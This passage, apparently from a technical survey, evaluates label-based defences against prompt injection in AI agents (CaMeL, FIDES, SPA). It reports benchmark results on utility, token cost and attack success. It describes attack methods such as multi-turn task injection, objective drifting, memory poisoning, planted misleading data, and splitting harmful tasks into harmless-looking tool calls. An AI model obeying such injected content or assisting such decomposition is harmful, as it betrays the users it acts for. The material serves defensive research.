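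The meaning of "without it" also differs between the systems. SPA's 53% comes from the same cautious planner with its label checks off, so its 24-point loss comes entirely from enforcing the policy. The protection differs too. SPA's 29% includes protection against a false account number on an invoice, which FIDES's 50% does not.

CaMeL's results vary most, from 77% to 30%, perhaps partly because of differences in tool documentation. CaMeL's planner writes its program in advance, so it needs a description of the format of each tool's result. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that AgentDojo's default tool descriptions leave this out, and that both it and CaMeL's original evaluation had to add it. A test without the extra descriptions would make CaMeL look worse than it is. The tests also used different models. In Nikolaou and colleagues' test, a stronger planner might have recovered many of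 the 22 plans that didn't do what the user wanted, but few of the 26 that CaMeL's policies blocked.

CaMeL performs worse when tasks are less predictable. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests ten defences on open-ended tasks, where the agent has to respond to what it finds. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that CaMeL completed none of these tasks in any setting. Like SecureClaw, DRIFT is a competing defence, so its designers had no reason to tune CaMeL carefully. Still, one would expect a very low score from a planner that commits to a whole program before it reads anything.

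Defences that don't use labels are a useful comparison. On those 76 tasks, the tool filter let 6.5% of attacks succeed and did not measurably reduce utility (69.7%, against 67.1% undefended), which makes it hard to beat on tasks this simple. A classifier that looks for injected text let 7.9% succeed, cut utility by 25 points to 42.1%, and offered no guarantee.

### The price in tokens

Kolluri and colleagues estimate that, with GPT-4o, FIDES cost 1.6 to 4.3 times as much per task as a planner with one context label, depending on the setting. The extra money pays for calls to the quarantined model and longer instructions. The highest average was still under four US cents a task.

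The design matters far more for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), an agent with a planner modelled on CaMeL used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while one with a planner modelled on FIDES used about 30 times as many, for similar utility. The FIDES-style planner reread the full history at every step, whereas the CaMeL-style planner ran only once. An agent that works for days takes many more steps, so the inflexible CaMeL-style design has an advantage.

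### What AgentDojo leaves out

AgentDojo's tasks are short, averaging between 2 and 12 turns in Kolluri and colleagues' tests, depending on the model, planner and setting. The planner with one context label needed fewer than seven turns on average, yet policies still reduced its utility by between a quarter and a half. The reset after each task also makes coarse labels look better than they would if the agent kept its context, because it would then carry an untrusted label into the next task.

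The evaluators also choose the labels, which affects both utility and security. Costa and colleagues chose theirs knowing which fields the attacks target. A company without that knowledge would have to mark more fields as untrusted, and its agents would finish less work. Or it might mark the wrong fields, and some attacks that the benchmark counts as stopped would succeed.

Scoring is another source of error. Costa and colleagues removed three kinds of attack from AgentDojo's count of successes:

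- attacks where the agent requested a tool and the policy blocked it, such as an invitation for an outsider to join the company's Slack;
- actions that the policy deliberately allows, such as a calendar entry with no participants;
- attacks that only change the agent's answer, such as a recommendation for a place of the attacker's choosing.

The first correction is clearly right. Whether the other two are right depends on what you want the defence to do. A traveller who books a worse hotel on the agent's advice has been harmed, even though no tool call broke a rule. Costa and colleagues point out that the misleading text still carries an untrusted label, which the software could show to the user. Their result of zero is best read as meaning that no forbidden tool call ran.

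Most of these evaluations also used attacks that weren't adapted to the defence. A perfect score against injected instructions is poor evidence that a defence will stop misleading data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL with GPT-5.2 against attacks that plant misleading data instead of instructions. With its normal policies, CaMeL let 23.1% of them succeed. Only a strict version, which also tracks implicit flows, stopped them all. The other defences let through 22.2% to 50.0%.

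A benchmark that tries each attack once also understates how often a persistent attacker can succeed. Narisetty and colleagues cite a test of Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, with an attacker who adapted to the model. The attack succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. An agent that reads strangers' text all week gives them that many attempts. These figures measure the model's own resistance. A correct label check returns the same result on the hundredth attempt as on the first, but a single-attempt benchmark can't show this advantage.

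### Attacks spread over many steps

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for attacks that unfold over several steps and adapt to what the agent does. It has 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments, some of them from AgentDojo. The maximum length of an attack ranges from 5 to 20 turns, depending on its type. Language models plan the attacks, carry them out and judge the results.

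In two of the five attack types, the attacker is the user. The more effective one splits a harmful task into tool calls that look harmless individually, and it succeeded in 73% to 96% of cases. Trust labels would do little to stop a malicious user, because the user's words count as trusted.

In the other three types, the attack comes from outside content. Task injection adds a harmful task to the one the user gave. Objective drifting gradually changes the agent's goal, for example from finding the cheapest product to favouring a brand. Memory poisoning plants text that the agent saves and later relies on. The table gives success rates in per cent, first without a defence and then with a classifier that looks for malicious instructions in tool results.

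| Model | Task injection | Objective drifting | Memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 93.1 / 6.9 | 92.2 / 25.3 | 48.0 / 41.2 |
| Llama-3.1 | 86.8 / 35.4 | 67.4 / 19.8 | 34.6 / 30.9 |
| GPT-4o | 79.9 / 12.7 | 79.2 / 13.3 | 63.3 / 31.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.5 / 2.8 | 73.7 / 7.8 | 51.3 / 38.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.1 / 13.8 | 15.8 / 15.8 | 67.3 / 55.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 5.3 / 5.3 | 38.8 / 32.7 |

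Spreading an attack over several turns makes it much more successful against some models. A single injected message of the kind used in AgentDojo succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 2.1% of cases, compared with 21.5% for task injection over several turns. For Gemini 3 Flash the two rates were nearly the same (41.0% and 43.1%), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted both attacks completely. Attacks on memory succeeded in more than a third of cases even against Claude. Giving the attacker more turns raised success rates more than letting it refine each message further.

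Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences built for single messages don't transfer reliably to long attacks, but in their tests the classifier prevented most task injections and, on four of the six models, most objective drifting. It did much worse against poisoned memory. Another simple defence, repeating the user's request at every round, cut memory poisoning on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 38.8% to 8.1% but left task injection on Qwen-3 slightly higher.

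None of the four defences tested uses labels, and nobody has tested labels against these attacks. A sound label should handle a slow attack as well as a fast one, because one untrusted message taints the context as thoroughly as five. But objective drifting ends in an ordinary purchase, which labels can stop only if the policy forbids purchases based on outside text.

### Sessions of hundreds of steps

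No published study appears to have tested a label-based defence on sessions of hundreds of steps. In the closest work, SPA's episodes last two to five requests, the simulated tasks of Gregory and colleagues have at most 20 tool calls and no language model, and AgentLAB stops at 20 turns and doesn't test labels. Agents that run for days are already in use, so there is least evidence about the sessions in which labels would have the most to track.

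A rough calculation suggests how the costs would add up. Suppose a job consists of five tasks like those in AgentDojo, all of which must succeed, and suppose their outcomes are independent. With o1's averages, the chance of finishing the whole job would be:

- 42% for the basic planner without policies (0.84⁵);
- 8% for FIDES with policies (0.608⁵);
- 2% for the basic planner with policies (0.444⁵).

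A 23-point gap on one task becomes a fivefold difference over five tasks. The last figure is too high, because it is calculated as if there were a reset after every task. In practice the outcomes aren't independent, since policies tend to block the same kinds of task every time. A job made up of tasks that suit FIDES would succeed much more than 8% of the time, while one that repeatedly has to act on strangers' instructions would stop at the first such task.
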